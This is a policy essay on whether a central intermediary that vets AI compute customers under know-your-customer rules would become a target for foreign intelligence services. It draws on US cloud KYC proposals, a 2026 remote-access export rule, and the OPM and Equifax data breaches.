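# Would a central body that vets AI compute customers become a target for state spies?

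## What a body that vets AI compute customers would hold

A business uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns it. Banks developed these checks, and since 2021 the US government has been trying to extend them to cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. AI is now a large part of the reason. AI developers need very large amounts of compute (the computing power, mostly on specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models). Most of them rent it, so providers are well placed to identify them.

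One design would move these checks from the cloud providers to a single trusted intermediary, which would examine customers and tell regulators only whether each one was cleared, refused or under review. Regulators would not have to hold the customers' files, but the intermediary would hold them all in one place. A foreign intelligence service might well make an unusual effort to obtain them, though how much effort depends on what they contain.

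### How developers rent compute

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that training compute has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and describes building and running their own data centers as impractical for most developers. Some developers rent from a hyperscaler, a very large general cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Others rent from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. A few of the biggest AI companies own their data centers or have a close partnership with a hyperscaler, so a scheme that covered only arm's-length customers would miss some of the most important users.

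In an ordinary rental, the customer opens an account, provides a payment method, and chooses the type, number and location of the chips. The provider switches on the machines and gives the customer control of them. The customer then runs its own software while the provider meters the chips and bills by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Large customers may reserve whole clusters for a year or more, but the provider still knows how many chips they have and for how long.

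*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers can use information they mostly already have to work out whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used. The paper also argues that providers cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. A vetting body could therefore easily collect workload details such as chip type, number of chips, hours, location and perhaps project names, but the model itself would be held elsewhere.

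Egan and Heim note that chip-hours convert into total computational operations, which is the usual measure of a training run's size. Suppose a bill shows 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 7,800,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations,

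which is about the size that outside estimates give for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. A regulator can do this sum from a bill, and so can anyone who steals the bill.

### Why governments want names

The American effort began as a response to hackers. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes foreign attackers who rent US servers, launch operations from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Many can rent through foreign resellers who may keep no record of their customers' identities. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, also worried that these attackers could rent enough compute to train models that would automate their attacks.

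US export controls on China were another reason to vet customers. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, but those buyers could still rent the chips over the internet. Egan and Heim saw this as a gap but also as an opportunity, because a provider can cut off a rental at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access and recommended KYC checks for any customer above a threshold of total operations. Providers would keep records and report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profiles, and the government could tell providers to refuse them service.

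Their scheme also had a domestic purpose, since a list of the largest compute users is a fairly good list of the people building the most capable models. Heim and colleagues agree and would have providers record and validate American customers too, at least those working at the frontier. A foreign intelligence service would learn much less from a file that left out American developers.

### The January 2024 proposal

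The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) is the most detailed official account so far of what a cloud provider might have to collect. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain at least:

- the customer's name, including every name under which a business has traded;
- an address, the places from which the customer would use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction whose law it was formed under;
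- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control or own at least 25 percent;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider would collect the same information from each foreign beneficial owner. It would then verify the information, through documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep this information, a copy or description of the documents, a description of the checks and their results, and an explanation of how it had resolved any substantial discrepancy. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

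The rule would mostly have exempted American customers. Once a provider had collected enough information to establish that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rule would no longer have applied to that account. The Bureau of Industry and Security read the rule as covering content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as well as rented servers, so a great many of the foreign customers would have had nothing to do with AI.

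The proposal would have left all of this identity data dispersed among the providers, where law enforcement could ask for it. But a provider would have had to report to the Commerce Department if it knew that a foreign person was renting its machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have had to send similar reports through their American supplier. So even this proposal would have given one holder, the government, the most interesting facts.

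There is no sign that Commerce ever finalized the proposal. The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, the one that called for the training reports. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, still listed the text as proposed, not enacted, in March 2025. In December 2026 the president of Microsoft was still asking the government to introduce a duty to screen, which suggests that none was in force.

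### The export rule of November 2026

What did come into force was an export control. Commerce had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore buy American chips and rent them to a company in China that had no right to buy them. The stated aim of the change, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop such arrangements from getting round the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

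The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case. A data center that takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived needs a licence at that point. One that already had such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems like those that online shops and social media companies use.

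Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is small compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier data center, and a mid-sized customer could easily exceed it.

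The rule obliges data centers and chip exporters to carry out what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places, but it does not set up a general identification scheme. A data center has to trace a large customer's ownership to the top to know whether it needs a licence, so it will presumably keep an ownership file on each one. Those files are dispersed, but the government is also collecting some names itself. An earlier rule from 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip exports to list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Licence applications under the November rule will probably add to what Commerce holds.

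Microsoft's policy framework, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), goes further. It recommends that providers identify who is obtaining frontier-scale compute, who ultimately controls the access, and whether later activity points to evasion or serious misuse. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the government to require large US cloud providers to do this and report questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). He sees it as an extra protection for dealing with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of such a model has no customer list to screen, but somebody still has to rent the chips to run it at scale.

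### Who would do the vetting

No single body vets AI compute customers, and nobody seems to have published a full design for one. Heim and colleagues use the term "intermediary" for the cloud providers themselves, which would stand between AI developers and the state. Each provider would vet its own customers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks look for laundered money.

The consortium option in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2024 comments on the Commerce proposal may be the closest thing to a shared body. The proposal itself barred providers from passing customer records to third parties in most circumstances, but relaxed that restriction for sharing threat information with one another or with "relevant consortia". Microsoft includes "protected information sharing" in the common baseline it wants governments to agree on. These are all channels for sharing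 information between those who hold it, and none of them requires a central store of customer files.

The reason to go further and combine the records is that customers can split their business. Egan and Heim already concede that a threshold would need collaboration between providers to limit evasion. Under the November rule, as Morrison Foerster explain it, the 12,000,000 threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could therefore take 11,000,000 units at each of three unconnected data centers, or 33,000,000 in all, apparently without any data center crossing the threshold. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly (and connecting the sites might well make them "linked"). But it could comfortably train several smaller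 models, or run finished ones for many users.

Three separate vetting departments would each see an unremarkable customer. An intermediary with all three customer lists would see the 33,000,000, and would have some chance of noticing the common ownership if the company had used a different subsidiary at each site. Joining records from different sources in this way, called linkage, is the main thing an intermediary could offer a regulator that separate providers could not, but anyone who stole the joined records would benefit from it too.

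### What a foreign service would learn

The intermediary would need to hold customers' identities, details of their workloads and its own verdicts. Some of these would be much more useful to a spy than others.

Some customers' identities are already public. OpenAI is known to have worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Spies would learn more from the names of customers who have not announced themselves, such as a start-up working in secret, a defence contractor, a foreign ministry's research arm, or a company with a hidden owner. The other details in the records may be worth more than the names. If an intermediary collected what the 2024 proposal listed, it would hold contact details, the account that pays the bill, and the internet addresses and hours at which a customer's administrators log in. A foreign intelligence service could use these to identify the few people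 who control a developer's machines, and to decide whom to approach with an offer and whom to send a convincing fake invoice. An ownership record might show which investor has enough influence to be worth cultivating.

Workload details would show who is training at scale, where and when. In the H100 example above, three entries on a bill were enough to work out the size of a training run. With a year of such entries for every large customer, an analyst could see which companies were increasing their training, which had switched to running finished models (a hint that a release was near), and which had suddenly stopped. A hacking team that wanted the model itself could use the locations to choose which data center to attack. An adversary government could also use the totals to estimate how far ahead or behind its own developers were, though it could already make a rough estimate from chip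 sales and power consumption. Most of this information goes out of date quickly, and a two-year-old training schedule is mainly of historical interest, whereas a record of a customer's beneficial owner may still be accurate after that time.

Verdicts are the most unusual item, because they record what the vetting body knows about its opponents. Suppose a foreign service runs ten front companies to rent compute. It will soon learn which are refused, since they don't get their chips. It cannot easily learn from outside which of the others are under review, or have been cleared only so that investigators can watch them. With a copy of the verdicts, it would know which fronts to abandon and which to keep using. If the file also contained the reasoning, it would be even more useful to the service. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record how they checked an identity and resolved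 discrepancies. Those records are sensible to keep for an auditor, but a foreign service could use them to build a front company that passes.

An intruder could also do harm by changing verdicts, not just reading them. If every cloud provider relied on the intermediary's answer, changing one entry from "refused" to "cleared" would clear that customer at all of them at once. If each provider did its own vetting, the intruder would have to change the verdict at each one separately.

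The value of the body's records to spies would depend partly on which customers it vets. If it vetted only foreign customers, it would hold little about leading American developers. It would still hold nearly all the verdicts that a foreign intelligence service cares about, since that service's front companies would mostly be foreign customers or posing as domestic ones. Egan and Heim, and separately Heim and colleagues, favor including domestic developers, which would add the richest workload details.

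### A short list compared with a consumer database

A compute register with a high threshold would be far smaller than the best-known stolen databases. The credit bureau Equifax lost data on well over a hundred million people in 2017, and the files that the US government's personnel office lost in 2014–2015 covered about twenty million. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. There can hardly be more than several hundred of those, or perhaps a few thousand if the threshold fell.

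Holding records on only a small number of customers would not make the body safe. Consumer data is worth stealing in bulk because each record is worth little, and ordinary criminals can sell it. Few criminals could use a list of companies training large models, apart from the payment details. The likely thieves or buyers are governments and perhaps commercial rivals, so the body would face fewer attackers, but on average more patient and better funded ones. A small file is also easier to steal. Moving a hundred million records out of a network takes time and may set off an alarm, while the essential facts about 500 compute customers would fit in an email attachment, or in the memory of an employee who had read the right pages.

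So the register would plausibly be a high-value target, with data worth unusual effort to obtain. People often call such a target a "honeypot", although in computer security that word means a decoy set out to attract intruders. If the intermediary instead had to vet everyone whom the 2024 proposal covered, down to small foreign users of proxy services, its database would also interest criminals, because it would hold a large number of consumer-style records alongside a few hundred exceptionally sensitive ones.

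### The objection to collecting the data at all

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, both objected in comments on the 2024 proposal that the customer data it called for would attract attackers. They were objecting to collection by the cloud providers, as nobody was proposing a central intermediary. If they are right, data held by separate providers attracts attackers too, so the objection is not specific to a central intermediary.

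The strength of the objection depends on how much of the data would be new. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that many providers were already collecting most of it. But companies that answered its first request for comments, in 2021, said there was no uniform set of data, though providers normally collected an email address and a payment method. If they were right, the proposal would have added ownership records and verification files at many providers that had never needed them, including small ones. The bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary. In the preamble, it gave no weight to the risk of theft in that decision.

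The two groups' argument most directly supports collecting less data and deleting it sooner. It doesn't establish whether one large store is safer than many small ones, because that depends on how well each holder defends itself and how much a thief gains from having everything together.

An intermediary would not necessarily reduce the number of copies of customer records. A cloud provider has to know whom to bill and for how many chip-hours, whoever does the vetting, so its systems will still hold its customers' identities and workload details in some form. The provider would not need the ownership papers, identity documents and notes on discrepancies if the intermediary collected them directly and sent back only a verdict. But if each provider gathered the full file, kept it for two years and forwarded a duplicate, the intermediary would give spies another place to steal it from.

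## The breach of US background-check files, 2014–2015

The US government keeps a very large collection of vetting files on the people who work for it. Before it lets anyone see classified information, investigators look into that person's past and an official decides whether to trust them. In 2014 the government's personnel department, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), ran these investigations for most agencies and kept the results. Intruders copied files on 21.5 million people that summer, and OPM did not find out until 2015. The theft is one of the closest known precedents for what a foreign intelligence service might do to a compute intermediary.

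### What OPM held

Anyone who needed a background check filled in one of several government forms, the best known of which is the SF-86. *Update on Recent Cyber Incidents at OPM* (2015), a notice from ISOO, the office that oversees the government's secrecy rules, lists what the files contained. Applicants gave their Social Security numbers and said where they had lived, studied and worked. Those seeking sensitive posts might also have to name their spouse, parents, siblings and close friends, list the foreign countries they had visited and the people they knew there, and disclose mental health treatment or illegal drug use. The files also covered criminal records and finances. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2016), the financial details included money trouble caused by gambling.

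OPM's investigators used the names and addresses to find people to interview and to check records with local police. Agencies ask about debts and foreign relatives to judge whether somebody could put pressure on an employee, and the answers would help a foreign intelligence service apply that pressure.

OPM also kept the files long after the investigations had ended. ISOO warned that the theft had very probably reached anyone OPM had investigated since 2000. Jason Chaffetz, the Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, asked at a hearing in June 2015 why the forms of people who were not under investigation had to be on the network at all. (The transcript is the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015).)

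### Two intruders, one of them unnoticed

The fullest public account of the intrusion is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican majority staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The dates below come mainly from the committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016).

The earliest known access to OPM's network dates from July 2012. Investigators inferred it from malware they found in 2015, and nobody knows what the intruders did in the first months. By November 2013 someone was seeking technical documents about OPM's systems, and investigators later linked activity in December to the theft of the personal files.

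In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The two organisations decided to watch the intruder, whom the majority report calls Hacker X1, to learn more about the operation. While they watched, X1 took manuals and other documents describing the systems that held the background files. A witness told the committee that these might have included account names, machine names and network addresses, which would have helped anyone who later tried to steal the files.

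By late May X1 had begun loading keystroke-logging software onto database administrators' workstations. Jeff Wagner, OPM's head of IT security operations, thought the danger of acting too early had passed and that, in words CBS News quotes, "the risk was becoming having them in too long". On 27 May OPM launched an operation to expel X1, which it called the "Big Bang". US-CERT and its partners concluded the next day that the intruder had gone.

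But another intruder, Hacker X2, had been inside since 7 May. X2 had logged in as an employee of KeyPoint, a company that did background checks for OPM, and had then installed malware and a way back in. OPM did not know about this intrusion, so the Big Bang left X2's access in place. The majority staff thought the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated.

In June X2 opened a remote session to servers that supported background investigations, and probably reached OPM's mainframe. The background files left the network in July and August. On 21 July OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, said in a television interview that there had been no breach in security and no loss of information. A year later she told the committee that she had meant personal information. Even that narrower claim was probably false by the time of the interview, although she had no way of knowing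 it.

In December 2014 the intruders moved from OPM's network to a Department of the Interior data center that housed OPM's personnel records, and took those as well. They took the fingerprints on or around 26 March 2015. Three weeks later a contractor on OPM's security team reported traffic to an internet domain whose name suggested an official OPM security site. Somebody had registered it a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America. By then X2 had been inside OPM's network for more than eleven months. US-CERT used what it learned at OPM to create search patterns for other agencies' networks, and found the intrusion at Interior with them.

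### Counting the people

OPM announced the thefts five weeks apart, in June and July 2015, and the two totals overlap. The background files covered 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for a check and 1.8 million were others, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The personnel records covered 4.2 million current and former employees. ISOO gives the overlap as 3.6 million, so the number of people affected was

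21.5 + 4.2 − 3.6 = 22.1 million.

OPM at first believed that the intruders had taken about 1.1 million people's fingerprints. *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) raised the figure to about 5.6 million people, all of them already counted in the total of 21.5 million.

These totals leave out most of the relatives, friends and foreign contacts whom applicants named, because the forms did not ask for those people's Social Security numbers. Archuleta told the committee that she did not believe anyone had calculated how many people applicants named on an average form. A foreign service reading the files could therefore learn something about far more than 22 million people, though often little beyond a name and an address.

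### The contractors

OPM paid private companies to do much of the investigative work for background checks, and intruders got into two of them. USIS detected an attack in June 2014 and told OPM. According to Krebs on Security (2015), the company offered credit monitoring to 27,000 employees of the Department of Homeland Security, and investigators concluded that Chinese hackers had broken in through a flaw in SAP business software. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the spies had moved from USIS to other companies owned by its parent, Altegrity, which then refused to let the department scan those companies' networks. OPM stopped USIS's work in August and later ended the contract. USIS left the background-check business and went bankrupt.

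KeyPoint's role is harder to establish. US-CERT found malware on two KeyPoint computers in September 2014, and OPM said it would warn more than 48,000 federal workers that their information might have been exposed. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, testified that neither US-CERT nor the company had found any sign that anyone had taken personal data. The day before his testimony, Archuleta had told senators that the intruder used a compromised KeyPoint login to get into OPM's network. Hess denied that KeyPoint was responsible for the breach at OPM, saying that the employee whose login was used had been working on an OPM system, not a KeyPoint one.

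CyberScoop reported an allegation that KeyPoint had stored OPM logins improperly. The dates don't show whether the intruders got their login this way. Krebs on Security dates the installation of malware on a KeyPoint web server to 5 June 2014, four weeks after X2 had used the login. The intruders must have obtained the login in some other way, or through an earlier intrusion that is not on the public record.

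Whoever was at fault, OPM had given a contractor's employee a way into its network, and an intruder with that person's password could use it too. A central store is only as safe as the firms connected to it. As far as is publicly known, the breaches at USIS and KeyPoint each put tens of thousands of people's data at risk. The background files at OPM covered about 450 times as many people as KeyPoint's 48,000. The stolen KeyPoint password would have been much less useful if it had not led to a central store.

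### What went wrong at OPM

The majority report's best-supported criticism is that OPM did not require more than a password from most users. At the time, 99 percent of users needed nothing else to get onto OPM's networks, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Federal agencies were supposed to require a second factor, such as an identity card that the user puts into the computer, so that a stolen password would not be enough. OPM began enforcing this for remote logins in early 2015. Ann Barron-DiCamillo, who ran US-CERT, testified that the change had shut the intruder out, but the background files and personnel records had been stolen before OPM made it.

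OPM also kept poor logs. It started recording traffic in and out of the main background-check system only in March 2014, after the theft of the manuals. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the United States would probably never know what the intruders had touched during a period of about 17 months starting in July 2012.

In 2014 OPM's inspector general found that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems had no valid security authorisation, the formal sign-off that somebody has assessed a system and accepted its risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the intruders later compromised some of these systems. The inspector general recommended that Archuleta consider shutting the 11 systems down. She said that retirees would then go unpaid and OPM could not issue new clearances. Her objection had merit, because a central body that the rest of government depends on every day is hard to shut down,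 even for a good reason.

OPM's spending was low for what it was protecting. Chaffetz said that the agency had spent roughly $577 million on information technology since 2008, about 80 percent of it on legacy systems, some of which ran on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Archuleta said that OPM had put nearly $70 million into new security controls in fiscal years 2014 and 2015. Barron-DiCamillo thought that most agencies were making up for years of underspending on security, and that OPM's networks in May 2014 were much like those of similar agencies. If so, OPM's weakness was fairly normal for a government office, even though its files were exceptional.

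More encryption would probably not have helped. Archuleta's advisers told her that the intruders had stolen the accounts of privileged users, for whom the system would decrypt the data anyway.

The majority staff concluded that the breach was preventable and blamed leaders who had ignored repeated warnings from the inspector general. Where they went into more detail, they claimed only that OPM could have significantly delayed the theft, and potentially prevented it or reduced the damage, by putting basic controls in place sooner. This weaker claim seems about right, given that the attacker had been on the network since 2012 and had stolen the manuals.

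The committee's Democrats did not support the report. In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (House Oversight Democrats, 2016), they described a "well-planned campaign" by a sophisticated adversary against both OPM and its contractors, and said the Republicans had neglected the contractors' role. They considered the government's security requirements for contractors inadequate. They also defended OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, who had resigned that February after repeated demands from Chaffetz. Nobody, including the intelligence agencies, had detected the attackers until OPM did so with tools Seymour had deployed.

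The two sides disagree much more about who was to blame than about what happened. A second login factor at OPM would have made a password stolen from a contractor less useful, and better rules for contractors might have prevented the theft. The Democrats' point about contractors would be harder for a compute intermediary to address, because good managers can fix their own logins fairly quickly but have less control over other companies.

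### What the thieves did with the files

Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. personnel management hack* (2016) reports that US intelligence officials linked the Chinese government to both thefts and that Beijing denied it. President Xi Jinping also denied it, according to MPR News' *OPM now says more than 5 million fingerprints were stolen in cyberattack* (2015). The Obama administration made no public accusation at the time. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *OPM* (September 2015), intelligence officials called the data a fair target that the United States would also pursue if it had the chance. The majority report tied the intrusions to Axiom and Deep Panda, hacking groups that security companies associate with China, but did not name a country. In September 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, confirmed that China was responsible, according to an article cited in CCDCOE's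 *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*.

The theft, its size and the US government's attribution are on the public record, but there is much less official information about what happened to the data afterwards. In July 2015 OPM had no sign that anyone had misused the data or passed it on, and in September officials had seen no evidence of anyone using the fingerprints to identify intelligence agents. Later accounts of how the data served Chinese counterintelligence come mostly from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials.

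The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled a number of officers out of the US embassy in Beijing. Krebs on Security explains that the breach could expose such officers because they often pose as State Department diplomats. Real diplomats had background files at OPM, but the CIA ran its own checks and kept its officers' files elsewhere. This protected the contents of the CIA's files, but anyone with the stolen OPM files and a list of embassy staff could look for likely officers by checking who had no file. According to the reports, the withdrawal was a precaution, and it does not show that China had identified anyone this way.

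In December 2020, Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reported a much larger claim. Three former US officials said that from around 2013, Chinese intelligence was rapidly identifying undercover CIA personnel who flew into African and European countries, and in some cases began watching them as soon as they had cleared passport control. The officials had no direct proof of how China did this, but they believed its analysts had combined several stolen data sets, including travel records and US personnel files. The CIA declined to comment and the Chinese embassy did not respond.

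It is hard to attribute all of this to the OPM breach, because the pattern began around 2013 and the known theft of background files took place in July and August 2014. The intruders may have taken something earlier, in the months for which OPM had no logs, and one former official told Foreign Policy that US intelligence had known of the initial hack since 2012. The first exposures may also have come from other data. Two former CIA officials recalled that China had been using databases of flights and passenger lists for espionage since about 2010. The OPM files could still have made such a system much better from 2014 onwards, which is roughly what the officials feared.

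Some of the magazine's other examples are even weaker evidence because they are only officials' suspicions, though these may have been right. Officials wondered whether the files had led to an increase in Chinese attempts to recruit Chinese American translators. They also thought China might have given Russia data that helped it identify CIA officers at the embassy in Moscow.

The best-attested effect of the breach is that US intelligence agencies changed their own screening procedures. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency who spoke under his own name, recalled a damage assessment across the agencies. Officials believed that China could use the files to work out what the government looked for in applicants, and design agents who would pass. The agencies made the changes in anticipation, so they bore the burden whether or not China ever sent such an applicant.

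Some officials also feared that China had not only copied files but altered them to gain leverage over the people in them. A source in the intelligence community raised the possibility with Krebs on Security that the intruders had granted clearances to people working for them. Neither account includes evidence of tampering, but OPM's logs were so poor that it would be hard to rule out.

### The files moved and stayed together

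The government responded by giving the files to a department better able to protect them. In 2016 the president put the Defense Department in charge of building and running the computer systems for background checks. The investigations later moved to one of its agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which now carries out around 2 million a year for most of the government. The files are still pooled, and nobody seems to have seriously proposed handing them back to the separate departments.

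Replacing OPM's old systems has gone badly. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the delays and costs. The Defense Department began work on the replacement, the National Background Investigation Services, in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones, and paused the project in early 2024. By then it was on track to spend $2.4 billion on the new system and on maintaining the old ones. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031.

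After the pause, the department gave up on building everything from scratch. As of February 2026, it was rewriting the old systems' code and moving the data to cloud-based infrastructure. It aimed to finish by the end of September 2027 and retire the old equipment the following fiscal year. Czyz found the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because managers had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project. MeriTalk reported that, at the same time, the agency's acting head promised Congress a proper schedule by March or April.

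By September 2025 GAO had made 15 recommendations on the project's management and cybersecurity, and only one, on management, was still open. But the system has many users to monitor, because it is meant to serve most federal agencies and more than 13,000 outside organisations that work with the government.

Computers now continuously check cleared employees against various records, and the number of alerts that somebody has to review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in mid-2025. The agency has also started using AI to make what one official called "little tiny decisions" before a human looks at the case, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. These changes may well make vetting faster and better, but they also mean that the pool holds fresher information than the one OPM lost.

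### How far the case carries over to compute

The OPM breach is a single case that people study because it was so bad, so it can't be used to estimate how often central bodies lose the files they hold. It does show that a capable intruder will spend a year or more getting into a vetting body, starting with the manuals for its systems. A compute intermediary should expect similar patience from a foreign service that rents chips through front companies.

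A new body could avoid several of OPM's failings. It would have no COBOL, and could require two-factor authentication and full logs from its first day. But it might not stay in good order through fifteen years of tight budgets, since OPM's condition was apparently ordinary. Like OPM, it might also become hard to shut down. If cloud providers needed its approval to accept a large customer, closing it for a month to deal with an intruder would hold up part of the AI industry, so there would be strong pressure to keep it running.

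An intermediary would be partly exposed to the kind of attack that came through KeyPoint. It would need a connection to every provider that used it, and perhaps to contractors who trace foreign ownership. But KeyPoint's employee had to work inside OPM's system, whereas a cloud provider only has to send in a file and get back an answer. If the intermediary limited providers' connections to that exchange, a spy with a provider's stolen login could do little more than submit false customers or see that provider's verdicts. Contractors who worked on the files themselves would be as dangerous as KeyPoint was.

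OPM's intruders had to move a huge quantity of data over many weeks, and its defenders still missed it, so an intermediary could hardly rely on noticing the theft of a much smaller set of files. But a body with a few hundred files could keep most of them on a machine with no network connection and have staff fetch one when a customer's circumstances changed. OPM's successor in running background checks, which handles 2 million investigations a year, could hardly work that way.

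The damage would probably fade faster too, because a company can change its administrators, its bank and its data center, while a person's fingerprints and relatives stay the same for decades. Ownership records would also be much less useful for blackmail, as they don't contain information about anyone's drug use or mental health.

The Beijing embassy episode suggests that leaving intelligence agencies and defence contractors off the intermediary's list to protect their names could expose them. A spy who stole the list and knew from another source which companies were using large numbers of chips could look for the ones that were missing.

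## The Equifax breach of 2017

OPM was a government office, but a compute intermediary might well be a private company. The best-known theft of personal data from a private company is the breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau. In the summer of 2017, intruders copied the names and Social Security numbers of nearly half the US population from its systems.

### People who cannot take their files elsewhere

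A credit bureau collects information on how people borrow and repay, and sells it to lenders deciding whether to make a loan, as well as to insurers, landlords and employers. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), the fullest official account of how the breach happened, lists Equifax, Experian and TransUnion as the three largest American bureaus. Lenders send them the information voluntarily. Borrowers don't choose a bureau, can't move their files to a competitor, and may never deal with a bureau except to dispute a mistake.

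A credit bureau has little commercial reason to protect the people whose data it holds well. A shop may lose customers if their card numbers are stolen, but Equifax's main customers are lenders, who need its reports just as much after a theft. CyberScoop quoted Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying, "We are not the customers, we are the product." The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, and saw no market penalty for failure and no meaningful penalty from regulators.

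This slightly overstates the case, because some of the paying customers did react. The tax service, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service all used Equifax to verify people's identities. According to GAO, all three assessed its security after the breach and changed their contracts, for example on how it must notify them of future breaches. The tax service also ended up with one fewer Equifax contract. The people whose data Equifax held had no similar way to put pressure on it.

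A compulsory compute intermediary would have a similarly weak incentive, and in one respect a weaker one. Lenders can choose among three bureaus, but if the law required every cloud provider to use a single intermediary, neither providers nor AI developers could go elsewhere, and the intermediary would lose no business after a breach. Only the government could dismiss the intermediary, and it might hesitate while the industry depended on the intermediary's approvals.

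However, the developers in the central body's files would be much better at complaining than Equifax's consumers were. There would be a few hundred of them, many with lawyers and lobbyists, and each would have a lot to lose. They could demand outside audits in return for supporting the law, and small start-ups in the register would benefit from the audits their larger rivals had won. This would only work if the register included the large American developers. If it covered only foreign customers, as the 2024 proposal mostly would have, the companies with the most influence in Washington would have none of their own data at risk.

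### One unpatched website and 51 databases

Equifax ran a website where people could upload documents to dispute errors in their credit reports. The site used Apache Struts, a popular, free set of tools for building web applications. On 8 March 2017, US-CERT publicly identified a flaw in Struts that let outsiders run commands on an affected system.

Equifax's security team ordered staff to fix every vulnerable system within 48 hours, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), which later brought a case against the company. But Equifax sent the warning to an out-of-date list of recipients, so it never reached the people responsible for the dispute site, and nobody checked that they had acted. A scan of the network a week after the warning also missed the flaw. Unidentified outsiders had already found it on 10 March, when they scanned Equifax's systems and confirmed that they could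 run commands, though they took no data.

GAO treats that visit as separate from the theft, which began on 13 May. The intruders came in through the same dispute site and sent queries to other databases. They found a store of personal information that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords. The site was connected to three databases, and the passwords let the intruders into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data, and moved the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections that looked like normal traffic.

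Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that has to be renewed periodically. Equifax had let the certificate expire, so the device let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. On 29 July, about 76 days after the theft began, an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks and then noticed commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax took the site offline the next day, told the FBI on 2 August, and told the public on 7 September, 40 days after the discovery.

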